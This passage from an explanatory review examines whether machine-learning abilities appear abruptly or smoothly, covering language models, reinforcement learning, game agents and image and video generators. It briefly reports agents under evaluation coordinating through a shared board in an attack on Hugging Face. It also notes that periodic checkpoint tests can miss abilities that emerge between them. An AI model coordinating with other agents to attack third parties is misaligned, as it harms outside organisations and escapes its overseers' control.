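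[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the quantity they are tracking and Δ is a fixed number of steps. If a score is 50, 51 and 60 at three successive checkpoints, the value at the middle one is 9 − 1 = 8. Every curve has a point where this value is highest, even a gentle one, so the formula can date a breakthrough but cannot show that one took place. A sudden change along one direction also need not produce a sudden change in what the model can do, because movement along other directions may smooth it out. The study is therefore better evidence of abrupt changes in parts of the mechanism than of abrupt changes in behaviour.

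*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* describes another change that the loss curve does not show. The researchers trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. Early in training, its output changed from fragments to recognizable words. The change was visible without plotting training steps on a logarithmic scale. But counting correct words is a form of exact match, in which one wrong letter makes the whole word incorrect, so gradual progress on single letters could explain part of the change in vocabulary.

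### The order in which abilities appear

If a model learns skills at separate moments, the order may be predictable even when the exact timing is not. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word, putting it in capitals or naming a country's currency, and 38 tasks that combine simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". For each model and task, they recorded the first checkpoint with at least 80% accuracy.

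All the models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came early, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning. The rank correlation between two models' orders, which would be 1 if identical and about 0 if unrelated, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs and was never below 0.64. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a combined task no earlier than the simple tasks it was built from. In 19 cases they learned it before one of those tasks, and in 3 before both.

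The agreement depends on using a fixed level of accuracy. The correlations dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues instead recorded the point at which each model reached a given fraction of its own best score. They suggest this is because a weak model can reach most of its best score early without being good at the task.

They also estimated how accuracy on a combined task would change over training without testing the model on that task at each checkpoint. They measured the model's internal activity when it did the task correctly, looked for other tasks with similar activity, and used those tasks' accuracy curves to estimate the combined task's curve. Across models, R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the estimates accounted for, averaged between 0.68 and 0.84.

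The method does not forecast later training, because estimating accuracy at a given checkpoint requires scores on the related tasks at that same checkpoint. It also needs examples that a model has answered correctly, so it cannot be used for an ability that no available model has. R² in this study measures whether the estimated curve has the right shape, not the right height. When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks for the estimates, R² for the largest model rose slightly to 0.86, but the average error grew from 10 to 24 percentage points.

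The study also provides little evidence about how abruptly each ability appeared, because it used only about 20 checkpoints per model, roughly 20 billion tokens or more apart. The whole transition that Olsson and colleagues observed, from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, would fit between two consecutive checkpoints.

### Reinforcement learning

After a reasoning model has learned to predict text, developers now train it with reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, there is no successful attempt to reinforce.

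Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a way around this and saw a very abrupt gain. They used a 4-billion-parameter language model and puzzles based on the game *Manufactoria*, in which a program must sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented the programming language and the puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions. In the type of puzzle they studied most closely, the program accepts a robot only if its tape contains a certain pattern. The model solved none of the test puzzles of this type, even with 128 attempts at each.

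Training made no progress when only complete solutions were rewarded, so Sun and colleagues began by giving partial credit for each test case a program passed. Partial scores rose for about 100 steps, then levelled off with fewer than one in 10,000 programs fully correct. The researchers then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps before climbing suddenly to nearly 100%.

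A model can still be changing during a long plateau. Each training step involved 768 attempts, so at a success rate of 0.01% the model would find a solution about once every 13 steps. At 1% it would find seven or eight per step, giving training many more successes to reinforce. If the odds of success started at 0.01% and doubled every 50 steps, the success rate would reach 1% after about 330 steps, 50% after 660 and 99% after 1,000. Steady growth in the odds would therefore look like a plateau followed by a jump. Sun and colleagues instead describe a moment when the model discovers the key strategy. They did not trace the mechanism inside the network, so their results show only that the behaviour changed abruptly.

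A similar jump occurred when the model was trained to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After about 200 steps, its success rate rose from near zero to about 70%. The trained model also solved 60–70% of problems that required combining skills it had only practised separately, but its success rate stayed near zero on problems that required a different kind of solution. On a harder type of *Manufactoria* puzzle, the model did not start learning even when it was given partial credit.

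The mix of training problems can affect whether progress is abrupt. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small transformer that can already perform single steps and must learn to chain them, with a reward only for the final answer. If the model gets each step right with probability 0.5, it solves 6% of four-step problems but only 0.4% of eight-step ones. Practice on four-step problems might raise that probability to 0.9. The model would then solve 43% of eight-step problems and could learn from those too, but it would still solve only about 0.1% of 64-step problems.

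Huang and colleagues proved that their model improves steadily when the difficulty levels in its training set are closely spaced, and in jumps after long plateaus when the gaps between levels are large. They saw the same pattern when training models to multiply numbers of different lengths. How abruptly a model improves therefore depends partly on which problems the developer chooses, much as the size threshold in Gu and colleagues' experiments depended on the share of biographies in the training text.

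Average scores over many problems tend to change more smoothly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the success rate R on new problems of the same kind as those in training with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used, R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the level at which the curve flattens, C_mid is the compute at which half of the gain has occurred, and B sets the steepness. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes an 81-fold increase in compute if B is 1 and a ninefold increase if B is 2. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested this formula and a simpler one in which the success rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Predictions at up to twice the compute used for fitting were highly reliable for mathematics and average scores, but less reliable for coding and planning.

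These smooth curves are compatible with sudden gains on particular kinds of problem. Sun and colleagues point out that the hardest problems have little influence on an average that includes many easier ones. The S-shaped fits also leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of training, because including them made the fits less stable.

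## Whether a change within one run implies a jump between models

A sudden gain during training does not by itself make a finished model much better than its predecessor. If a network gains each of thousands of skills suddenly, but at different times, its overall progress is smooth. But if one model's run ends just before an ability would have appeared, and the next model's run ends just after, users will see a jump.

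### Many abrupt steps in a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out the averaging argument mathematically. They assume that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, and that a network either has each one or lacks it. A well-trained network learns the most frequently needed skills first, so a larger network differs from a smaller one only in how many it has learned. They also assume that the kth skill in this order is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(a+1), where a is a positive constant.

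Suppose that every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it. The avoidable loss after n skills is then proportional to the combined frequency of all the missing ones:

avoidable loss ∝ (n+1)^−(a+1) + (n+2)^−(a+1) + … ≈ n^−a / a

If a is 1, the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

| Skills learned | Share of avoidable loss left | Fall in the remaining loss when the next skill arrives |
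|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.10% |

Each skill still arrives all at once, but by the thousandth the steps are too small to see on a graph of the loss.

Michaud and colleagues connect this to model size by assuming that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. The number of skills is then proportional to the number of parameters, N, and the avoidable loss falls as N^−a. They measured an exponent, a, of 0.083 for the open Pythia models. With that exponent, a model with 10,000 skills has an avoidable loss only 17% lower than a model with 1,000, so 9,000 sudden gains produce a small, smooth improvement. The averaging argument therefore explains why the loss curve has no jumps, but it doesn't imply that each new model can do only slightly more than the last.

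### Evidence for separate skills

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to tell whether three particular bits out of a hundred contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks were much more common than others, following a power law with a = 0.4. During training, the loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. Each subtask also had a rough network size below which networks failed and above which they succeeded. In this dataset, subtasks that were learned suddenly within a run also showed jumps between networks of different sizes, and averaging over subtasks hid both patterns.

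The theory fits ordinary text less well. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting most tokens takes many skills. They also acknowledge that a smooth underlying process may be a simpler explanation, and that drops on single tokens could be noise, since they had only one training run at each size.

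As a further test, they grouped tokens that seemed to depend on the same parts of a small model. If each group corresponds to a skill, the group sizes should fall as a power law with an exponent of about 1.08. The measured exponent was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agrees with the theory but is too imprecise to support it strongly.

Other theories differ on how networks acquire the skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law in frequencies from properties of the data, but suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how the loss falls with network size but usually underestimates how fast it falls over training steps. The quantization model is therefore a better guide to differences between finished models than to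 when a skill will appear within a run.

### Runs that end before or after a transition

Suppose a developer trains two models on 100 billion tokens each. The larger model gains an ability after 80 billion tokens, while the smaller one would have needed 110 billion. Only the larger model has the ability when training ends, although 10% more training would have given it to the smaller one.

The Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues studied show how this could happen. As with the repeated digits, larger models learned earlier, on average, to do other tasks, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives an object. The timing varied between copies of the same size. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next.

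Other transitions happen too early in training to separate finished models. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. All three had gained it by about 2.1 billion tokens. Training continued to about 300 billion, so every finished model had the ability. Size may still have affected the timing somewhat, because the previous public checkpoint was at 1.07 billion tokens and the models could have gained the ability at different points in between.

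A jump between finished models therefore requires an ability that appears close to the end of a run. Under the quantization model, every run has some. If a skill's learning time is inversely proportional to its frequency, the nth most common skill arrives at a step proportional to n^(a+1). With a = 0.083, about 9% of a model's skills arrive in the last tenth of its run, and doubling the length of the run would add 90% more skills. Each new model would show many individual jumps, all in skills rarely needed to predict text, while the loss continued to fall smoothly.

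Chance affects the timing as well. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds, and induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. If the runs had stopped in the middle of that range, some networks would have had the ability and others would not. A difference between two released models, each the product of one run, can therefore be partly due to chance.

### When averaging removes a jump

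Averaging works best for a broad score that depends on many skills, when those skills appear independently and the models are close in compute.

How a task combines skills matters more than how many it needs. Michaud and colleagues infer that a score will rise gradually if the relevant skills are far apart in the order of learning, and suddenly if the task depends on one skill or on several learned close together. Their inference assumes that each skill improves the score separately, as in an exam with ten questions that each need a different skill. If every question needs all ten skills, the score stays at zero until the model learns the last one, however far apart they are. A long project in which every step must succeed is more like this second exam.

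Correlation between skills also limits averaging. Consider a score that gives equal weight to 100 skills, each with a 10% chance of appearing between one model and the next. The expected gain is 10 points. If the skills appear independently, the actual gain typically differs from this by about 3 points. If all of them depend on one mechanism, there is a 90% chance of no gain and a 10% chance of a gain of 100 points. For a correlation r between any two skills, the standard deviation of the gain is

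30 × √(0.01 + 0.99r) points

With r = 0.3 this is about 17 points. Adding more skills hardly helps, since even with an unlimited number it would be 16.

The evidence on whether abilities change together is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that simple tasks appeared one after another, in a similar order in different models, which favours the view that separate jumps average out. But induction heads help with many kinds of text at once, and Barez and colleagues report that induction heads and heads that follow grammatical links can form during the same period of training. They also describe controlled experiments in which many heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually but their combined effect changed sharply, so a total is not always smoother than its parts. However, the induction transitions seen in language models come early in training, by 21 billion tokens at the latest in the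 models Howe tested. These studies do not show a comparable shared change late in a long run.

Two models trained with very different amounts of compute can differ greatly in ability without any abrupt learning. Suppose 100 skills have thresholds spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a thousandfold range of compute. A model with twice its predecessor's compute gains about 10 of them, one with ten times the compute gains about 33, and one with a thousand times the compute gains all 100. A developer could divide the largest of these gains into smaller steps by training models in between. If a single skill has a sharp threshold, intermediate models only show more precisely where the jump occurs.

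### Grokking in ordinary pretraining

Grokking would be an especially hard transition for a developer to manage, because the training loss levels off long before the ability appears. However, in the original experiments, small networks trained on the same examples many times. In ordinary pretraining, a model sees most of its text only once, so it has little opportunity to memorize an example before finding the general rule.

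Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for the effect in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model sends a token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. They used ten checkpoints spaced about 120,000 training steps apart. For each of four domains (mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge), they took 10,000 training texts and 10,000 test questions. They counted a text as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value.

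Li and colleagues found a pattern they call local grokking. Different groups of texts reached a stable loss at different times, and accuracy on similar test questions rose some time afterwards. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorized later. Scores in mathematics and code began to rise only after the model had memorized many more texts than it needed for the other two domains. They found no grokking across the whole model, meaning no point at which it had memorized most of its data and then improved on most tests together.

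The model also kept changing internally after the loss on a text had settled. The sequences of experts that handled similar texts became more alike, and the measure of this similarity correlated with test accuracy at an absolute value of at least 0.92 in every domain. Training loss tracked test accuracy much less consistently. But each correlation was calculated from at most ten checkpoints.

The study is weaker evidence for grokking than its title suggests. A model can have a low loss on a text it has never seen, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalization instead of memorization. They also grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly, so each group's accuracy had to rise around then. With so few checkpoints, they could not show how quickly it rose. The study is stronger evidence that test results can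 improve well after the loss on related text has levelled off.

Barez and colleagues caution that pretraining differs from the standard grokking experiments in dataset size, weight decay and number of passes through the data, and that researchers have not shown that the quantitative results carry over. If large models do grok, results from OLMoE suggest that they do so at different times for different material, so the gains would tend to average out.

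### Abilities that appear between checkpoints

Smooth average progress does not protect a developer against a dangerous ability that appears suddenly. Howe measured how much better the Pythia models predicted a random sequence the second time it appeared, and found a large change between two consecutive public checkpoints. After 1.07 billion training tokens, repetition lowered the loss by 0.022. At the next checkpoint, it lowered the loss by 9.7, which makes the correct token about 16,000 times more probable. Because of such transitions, Barez and colleagues conclude that testing intermediate checkpoints offers only limited assurance about the final model.

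If a developer tests a model each time the number of training tokens doubles, an ability that appears just after the halfway point can go unnoticed for almost half the run. Testing the finished model could still reveal the ability before release, but that may be too late if the model can act during training, for example by running code in reinforcement learning.

According to Liu and colleagues, developers mainly monitor training through the overall loss or by running benchmarks such as MMLU at intervals. A narrow ability barely affects the loss, and a benchmark that mixes many skills does not show which one is missing. Liu and colleagues propose tracking a set of simple tasks instead, to see whether a model is ahead of or behind the usual schedule. Testing a partly trained model also takes extra work because, as Li and colleagues point out, the model usually needs fine-tuning before it can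 follow a test's instructions.

Two checkpoints with the same score may differ in what they can learn next. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares versions of the open model OLMo-2 saved after training on 462 billion and 839 billion tokens. Both solved 3.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, the earlier version solved at most 8.5% and the later one at most 55%. The initial scores were measured with each version always choosing its most probable token. The later version might already have solved more problems if the researchers had sampled many attempts, but the initial scores did not show this difference.

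Fine-tuning checkpoints before testing them can reveal some of these hidden changes. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that this shift is equally large for models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss.

Testers can also look inside the network for a mechanism that forms before the ability does. In OLMo-2 after 1 billion tokens of training, Howe found attention to the preceding token, which induction depends on, although the model could not yet do induction. It could by the next public checkpoint, at 21 billion tokens. But this kind of mechanism can also form when the ability will not follow. Howe trained ten small networks that were unable to learn induction. Their training data was an artificial language in which attending to the preceding token was useful for another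 reason, and all ten developed that attention.

Abilities can also fade during training. The induction score of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model had fallen from 0.93 to 0.36 by the time it had trained on 67 billion tokens, so an ability measured partway through a run may be much weaker at a later checkpoint.

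## Game agents, multi-agent training and image generators

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that process text or do arithmetic. Game-playing agents and image generators learn from other kinds of data, often with different objectives. If abilities also appear abruptly in these systems, language alone cannot explain why abilities appear abruptly.

### Playing strength in board games

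Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 agents to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. The agents used AlphaZero, a DeepMind method for learning games through self-play. A neural network suggests moves, a search through possible continuations improves on them, and the network trains on the resulting games.

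Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the agents during training, had them play one another, and calculated an Elo rating r for each. The ratings of two players give the chance that A beats B:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

The best rating available for a given amount of compute rose by about 500 points with each tenfold increase in compute. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of their games. Jones looked for spikes, which might have meant that an agent had discovered some key insight, and found none. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports similarly regular growth in Connect Four and Pentago, so the pattern is not limited to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that when a rating rises with the logarithm of compute, playing strength, which sets the odds of winning, follows a power law.

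The choice of measure matters here too. Jones set the rating of a perfect player at zero. An agent rated −1,000 would beat that player 0.3% of the time, one rated −500 about 5% of the time, and one rated 0 half the time. Each 500-point step takes the same tenfold increase in compute, but someone who recorded only wins against the perfect player would see almost no progress and then a sudden jump.

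The curve also starts flat, because agents below a minimum amount of compute play no better than random. The ability to play Hex on a large board is therefore emergent by Wei and colleagues' definition. It was still predictable, because extrapolating from small boards gave accurate curves for larger ones. The compute needed for perfect play grew about sevenfold each time the board became one cell wider.

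A smooth rise in an agent's rating does not show that it learned every part of the game smoothly. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) tested whether an AlphaZero agent could use particular Hex concepts to win. The agent's results improved about halfway through training. For one concept, the bridge (a link between two pieces that the opponent cannot cut with a single move), the network contained some relevant information earlier, but the agent could not act on it until about 60% of the way through training.

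### Intrinsic performance

In games without an opponent, the usual measure of performance is the return, the total reward an agent collects in one attempt. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, explain why the return can rise unevenly. In the shooting game StarPilot, an agent earns 1 point for each enemy destroyed and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but an agent with that skill needs little more to average 15 or 20.

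They therefore replaced the return with intrinsic performance, the minimum compute needed to reach that return with a model of any size in the same family. Suppose the best agents score 10 points with 4 units of compute and 20 points with 5 units. Their intrinsic performance is then 4 and 5 respectively, so doubling the score raises intrinsic performance by 25%.

For the best agents, intrinsic performance equals compute by definition, so their smooth curve is no discovery. The finding concerns all the other agents, which were too large or too small for the training they received. Hilton and colleagues found that intrinsic performance I in several games approximately follows

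I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the game, and the other symbols are positive constants. The form is almost the same as that of a scaling law for language models.

The method converts known scores into compute, so it cannot be used to predict what score an agent will reach with more compute than anyone has tried. That prediction requires a measure that is itself smooth, which Hilton and colleagues found in some games. On the easy setting of CoinRun, where an agent either collects a coin or fails, the ratio of failures to successes fell by about 60% with each tenfold increase in intrinsic performance. But they left out early training, when agents still failed more than a third of the time, so this trend does not cover the period in which the agents first learned to reach the coin.

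*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) adapts Elo ratings to single-player games. Two agents play the same levels, and the one with the higher return on each level wins it. The researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings of agents trained with 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs and extended it to larger runs. In Craftax, a game of survival and exploration, the line predicted ratings of 2,043 at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and 2,267 at 10¹⁹, and the measured ratings were 2,088 and 2,186. A similar line fitted to the average return was far off at 10¹⁸. The Elo forecast was much closer, though the last tenfold increase in compute added only about 100 points instead of the predicted 224.

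Agents in Craftax also replaced one skill with another while the overall trend stayed smooth. They first learned to fight enemies. At around 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs they learned to enter a dungeon, which brings more reward, and largely stopped fighting. A larger model was ahead of a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, behind it at 3 × 10¹⁴, and ahead again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the smaller model did better during the switch because it got more game experience for the same compute, and replacing an old skill with a new one required no extra capacity.

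### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied AlphaZero's network as it learned chess over a million training steps. At successive checkpoints, they tested how well a linear formula could recover human chess concepts, such as king safety or a threat of checkmate, from the network's internal activity.

Many concepts started to become recoverable at around step 32,000. The overall evaluation of a position by Stockfish, a conventional chess program, was hard to recover before step 16,000, and its recoverability levelled off by about step 128,000. The researchers scored this concept by the share of its variation that the formula explained. This metric is continuous, so all-or-nothing marking did not create the rise. The rise took up about a ninth of the run, but the amount of training increased eightfold over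 that period, so the rise would look much less sudden on a logarithmic axis.

The network's choice of moves changed even faster. For the first 25,000 steps it gave all opening moves roughly equal probability. It then adopted 1.e4, moving the king's pawn two squares, within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run. Playing strength rose quickly in the same period. In games from sharp, tactical openings, the version from step 64,000 was rated 365 points higher than the one from step 32,000, while the next doubling of training added 152 points.

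McGrath and colleagues suggest that the order of learning explains the timing. The network learned the approximate value of the pieces between steps 10,000 and 30,000. Before that, it could not exploit the advantage from a good opening, so the results of its games did little to favor good openings. Self-play strengthens such effects because a better network also produces better games to learn from.

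These results show when the network contained information about a concept, but they do not prove that the network used it. A second training run gave very similar timings. Chance affected some choices. In one well-known opening, two of four runs settled on one standard reply and two settled on another, and experts consider the two replies about equally good.

### New behaviour in deeper networks

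The clearest jumps in performance with network size in this area come from simulated robots. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained agents to reach a commanded position with no demonstrations and no reward for partial progress. Earlier networks for such tasks had about 2 to 5 layers. Wang and colleagues tested networks with up to 1,024 layers and found that performance often jumped at a particular depth. The jump came at 8 layers for a four-legged robot in a large maze and at 64 layers for a humanoid in a U-shaped maze.

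The humanoid's behaviour also changed with network depth. With 4 layers, it fell over or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked upright. When a wall stood in the way, an agent with 64 layers collapsed on the ground, while one with 256 vaulted over the wall.

The scores alone are weak evidence of a sudden change. They count how many of 1,000 time steps the agent spends near its goal, so an agent that walks most of the way gets the same zero as one that never stands up. The researchers also mostly doubled or quadrupled the depth from one network to the next, which leaves wide gaps between the depths they tested. Vaulting a wall looks like a different strategy rather than a better version of falling, but a few recorded examples cannot show how gradually it developed between 64 and 256 layers.

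In another experiment, which helps explain the jumps, Wang and colleagues let one network explore and trained two others, one deep and one shallow, only on the experience it gathered. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the explorer was deep, but both did badly when the explorer was shallow. A deeper network therefore learns more from the same experience and also finds more useful experience.

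### Hide-and-seek

In multi-agent training, other learning agents are part of the environment. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which teams of one to three agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move. After that, each hider received +1 at every time step when all hiders were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. Neither team received a reward for touching the objects.

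| Strategy | Team | Approximate episodes played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | both | early in training |
| Building forts from boxes | hiders | 25 million |
| Climbing into forts with ramps | seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far away | hiders | 110 million |
| "Surfing" to the fort on top of a box | seekers | 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes before building | hiders | after box surfing |

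Each strategy made the next one worth learning. Ramps are of little use to seekers until hiders build forts, and hiders have no reason to lock ramps away until seekers climb them. Once seekers used ramps, hiders took only 10 million episodes to learn to lock them away, which Baker and colleagues had expected to be the last stage. Seekers then took about 270 million episodes to get around this defence by box surfing, which relied on a quirk of the simulation that let agents move a box while standing on it.

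A discovery by one team lowers the other team's score because their rewards are exact opposites. Suppose hiders in forts stay out of sight for 80% of the scored time. Their average reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per step. If seekers learn to use ramps and the hidden share falls to 40%, the hiders' average drops to −0.2 and the seekers' rises from −0.6 to 0.2. The hiders can build forts as well as before, but the forts now protect them less.

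Reward is a poor guide to skill for the same reason. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to stop box surfing, probably because small teams often lacked the time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues also retrained the agents on five other tasks, such as remembering a starting position or building a shelter. Experience of hide-and-seek helped on three of them, and the differences were modest, so the sequence of strategies did not amount to a broad jump in ability.

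### Shared vocabularies

A group can go through a sharp transition without any of its members becoming more capable. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, looks back at a 2006 computer model in which simple agents met in pairs, proposed names and learned from each exchange. The agents could go from using competing names to all using the same one, though none of them could see the whole group. The transition was sharper in larger groups. The agents followed the same rules before and after it, so testing a single agent would not have revealed the change.

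Groups of language models behave in related ways. In experiments that Baronchelli describes, groups developed shared conventions and sometimes a collective bias that no single model had, and changing the number of agents could strengthen, create or reverse a bias. Reports from 2026 describe conventions spreading among agents in much less controlled settings. In one case, agents under evaluation at OpenAI used a shared message board to coordinate activities that included an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These reports show that a group's behaviour can change in ways that cannot be predicted from scaling curves for one model, although Baronchelli notes that they do not show the same sharp transition as the 2006 model.

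### Legible text in images

*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) introduced Parti, a Google model that generates images from written descriptions. The researchers trained it at four sizes: 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. As size increased, its Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of image quality that compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), fell steadily from 14.10 to 10.71, 8.10 and 7.23.

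In the published examples, only the largest version, with 20 billion parameters, accurately wrote "Welcome Friends!" on a sign held by a kangaroo. It was also the only one to draw a correct Porsche 356. The 3-billion-parameter version drew a clean picture of a car that doesn't exist. But when people compared these two versions on a wide range of descriptions, they judged the larger one a better match to the text in only 62.7% of cases.

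Writing a phrase correctly is a form of exact match. Parti also generated 16 images for each description and a second model chose the best, which may have made the change look even steeper. "Welcome Friends!" has 14 letters. If errors on different letters are independent, the chances of writing it correctly are as follows.

| Chance of drawing a letter correctly | All 14 correct in one image | At least one correct image in 16 |
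|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7% | 10% |
| 80% | 4.4% | 51% |
| 90% | 23% | 98% |

A moderate improvement in drawing letters could therefore take the model from usually failing to almost always succeeding, provided the second model picks the right image. The published examples don't show whether this happened, because the paper gives no success rate for written text at each size and there is no model between 3 billion and 20 billion parameters.

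### Combining attributes

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied the same kind of effect where they could measure each part. They trained a diffusion model, which creates an image by gradually removing noise, on images of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training set contained only some of the eight combinations. They then asked the model for new combinations, such as a small blue triangle, which differed from every training example in at least two attributes.

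The model learned the combinations in its training set first, then those that differed in one attribute, and produced small blue triangles only at around the 40th pass through the data. Okawa and colleagues defined success on a combination as the product of the probabilities that its shape, size and colour were right:

success = P(shape) × P(size) × P(colour)

If all three probabilities rise together, success behaves like exact match on a three-token answer. Success rises more abruptly when one attribute lags behind, as colour did in the experiment. Suppose shape and size are already at 0.95 while colour is at 0.1. The probability of success is 0.09, and the average of the three probabilities is 0.67. If colour improves to 0.9, the probability of success jumps to 0.81, while the average rises only to 0.93.

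The experiment showed that colour was the bottleneck, and that the model had learned much of the task before its combined score reflected it. The multiplication is not an experimental finding, because the researchers defined success as a product. That definition is reasonable, since a small red triangle is the wrong image.

Okawa and colleagues also give a formula for tasks that need n separate abilities. If a model has a probability p of learning each ability at any step and never forgets one, the chance that it has all of them after t steps is

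P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

They describe the curve as much sharper when n is large. With p = 0.01, the formula gives these figures:

| Abilities needed | Steps to a 10% chance | Steps to a 50% chance | Steps to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 |
| 4 | 82 | 183 | 363 |
| 16 | 200 | 314 | 500 |

The climb from 10% to 90% takes longer for sixteen abilities (300 steps) than for one (219 steps). It looks sharper for sixteen because it starts after a long wait, especially on a logarithmic axis, where the climb spans a 2.5-fold increase in training instead of a 22-fold one. The wait grows slowly, and going from 4 abilities to 16 delays the halfway point by only about 130 steps.

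The formula assumes that abilities are independent and equally hard to learn, which was not true even for the coloured shapes. In another test, on photographs of faces with gender, smiling and hair colour as the attributes, the results only partly followed the expected order.

### Video models in 2025 and 2026

Video generators show that progress can be uneven within one kind of system. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) describes visual tasks that Google's Veo 3 could do without specific training, and compares it with Veo 2, released about half a year earlier, to show how rapidly performance was improving. In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3 and found it promising at keeping short scenes consistent but weak at long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic.

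Later studies disagree about whether bigger or newer models understand physics better. *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (2026) reports substantial gains from one model version to the next. But new versions usually differ in data and training as well as size, and size alone seems to help less. In *PhysVid* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model given extra information about the physics of each part of a clip scored about 33% higher on a test of physical common sense than a standard 14-billion-parameter model. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites evidence that video models struggle to apply even simple mechanics to situations outside their training data. On the physics problems in *Apple-π* (2026), the best video model, Seedance 2.0, averaged 0.473, and two image generators with stronger language understanding did considerably better on most parts of the test.

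*The Flip Test* (2026) reports the most recent and least encouraging results. It has a model generate videos from pairs of similar opening frames that should lead to opposite outcomes, and counts a pair only if both videos are right. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, but no model exceeded 5.3% on simulated scenes. The strict scoring exaggerates the failure, because a model that produces the same outcome for both frames gets one right but scores zero. However, the scoring doesn't explain why larger models, newer generations and extra training on physics brought negligible gains. The curve is flat for now, but like GPT-3's flat results on Word in Context, this is poor evidence about what a much larger model would do.

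### Which causes are general

Image generators, like language models, improve late and steeply on tasks that require several things to go right at once. Broad measures also hide changes in particular skills, as image quality did for Parti and Elo ratings did in Craftax. Neither effect depends on language, so future systems of many kinds are likely to show similar jumps on narrow tasks, even where overall progress is smooth.

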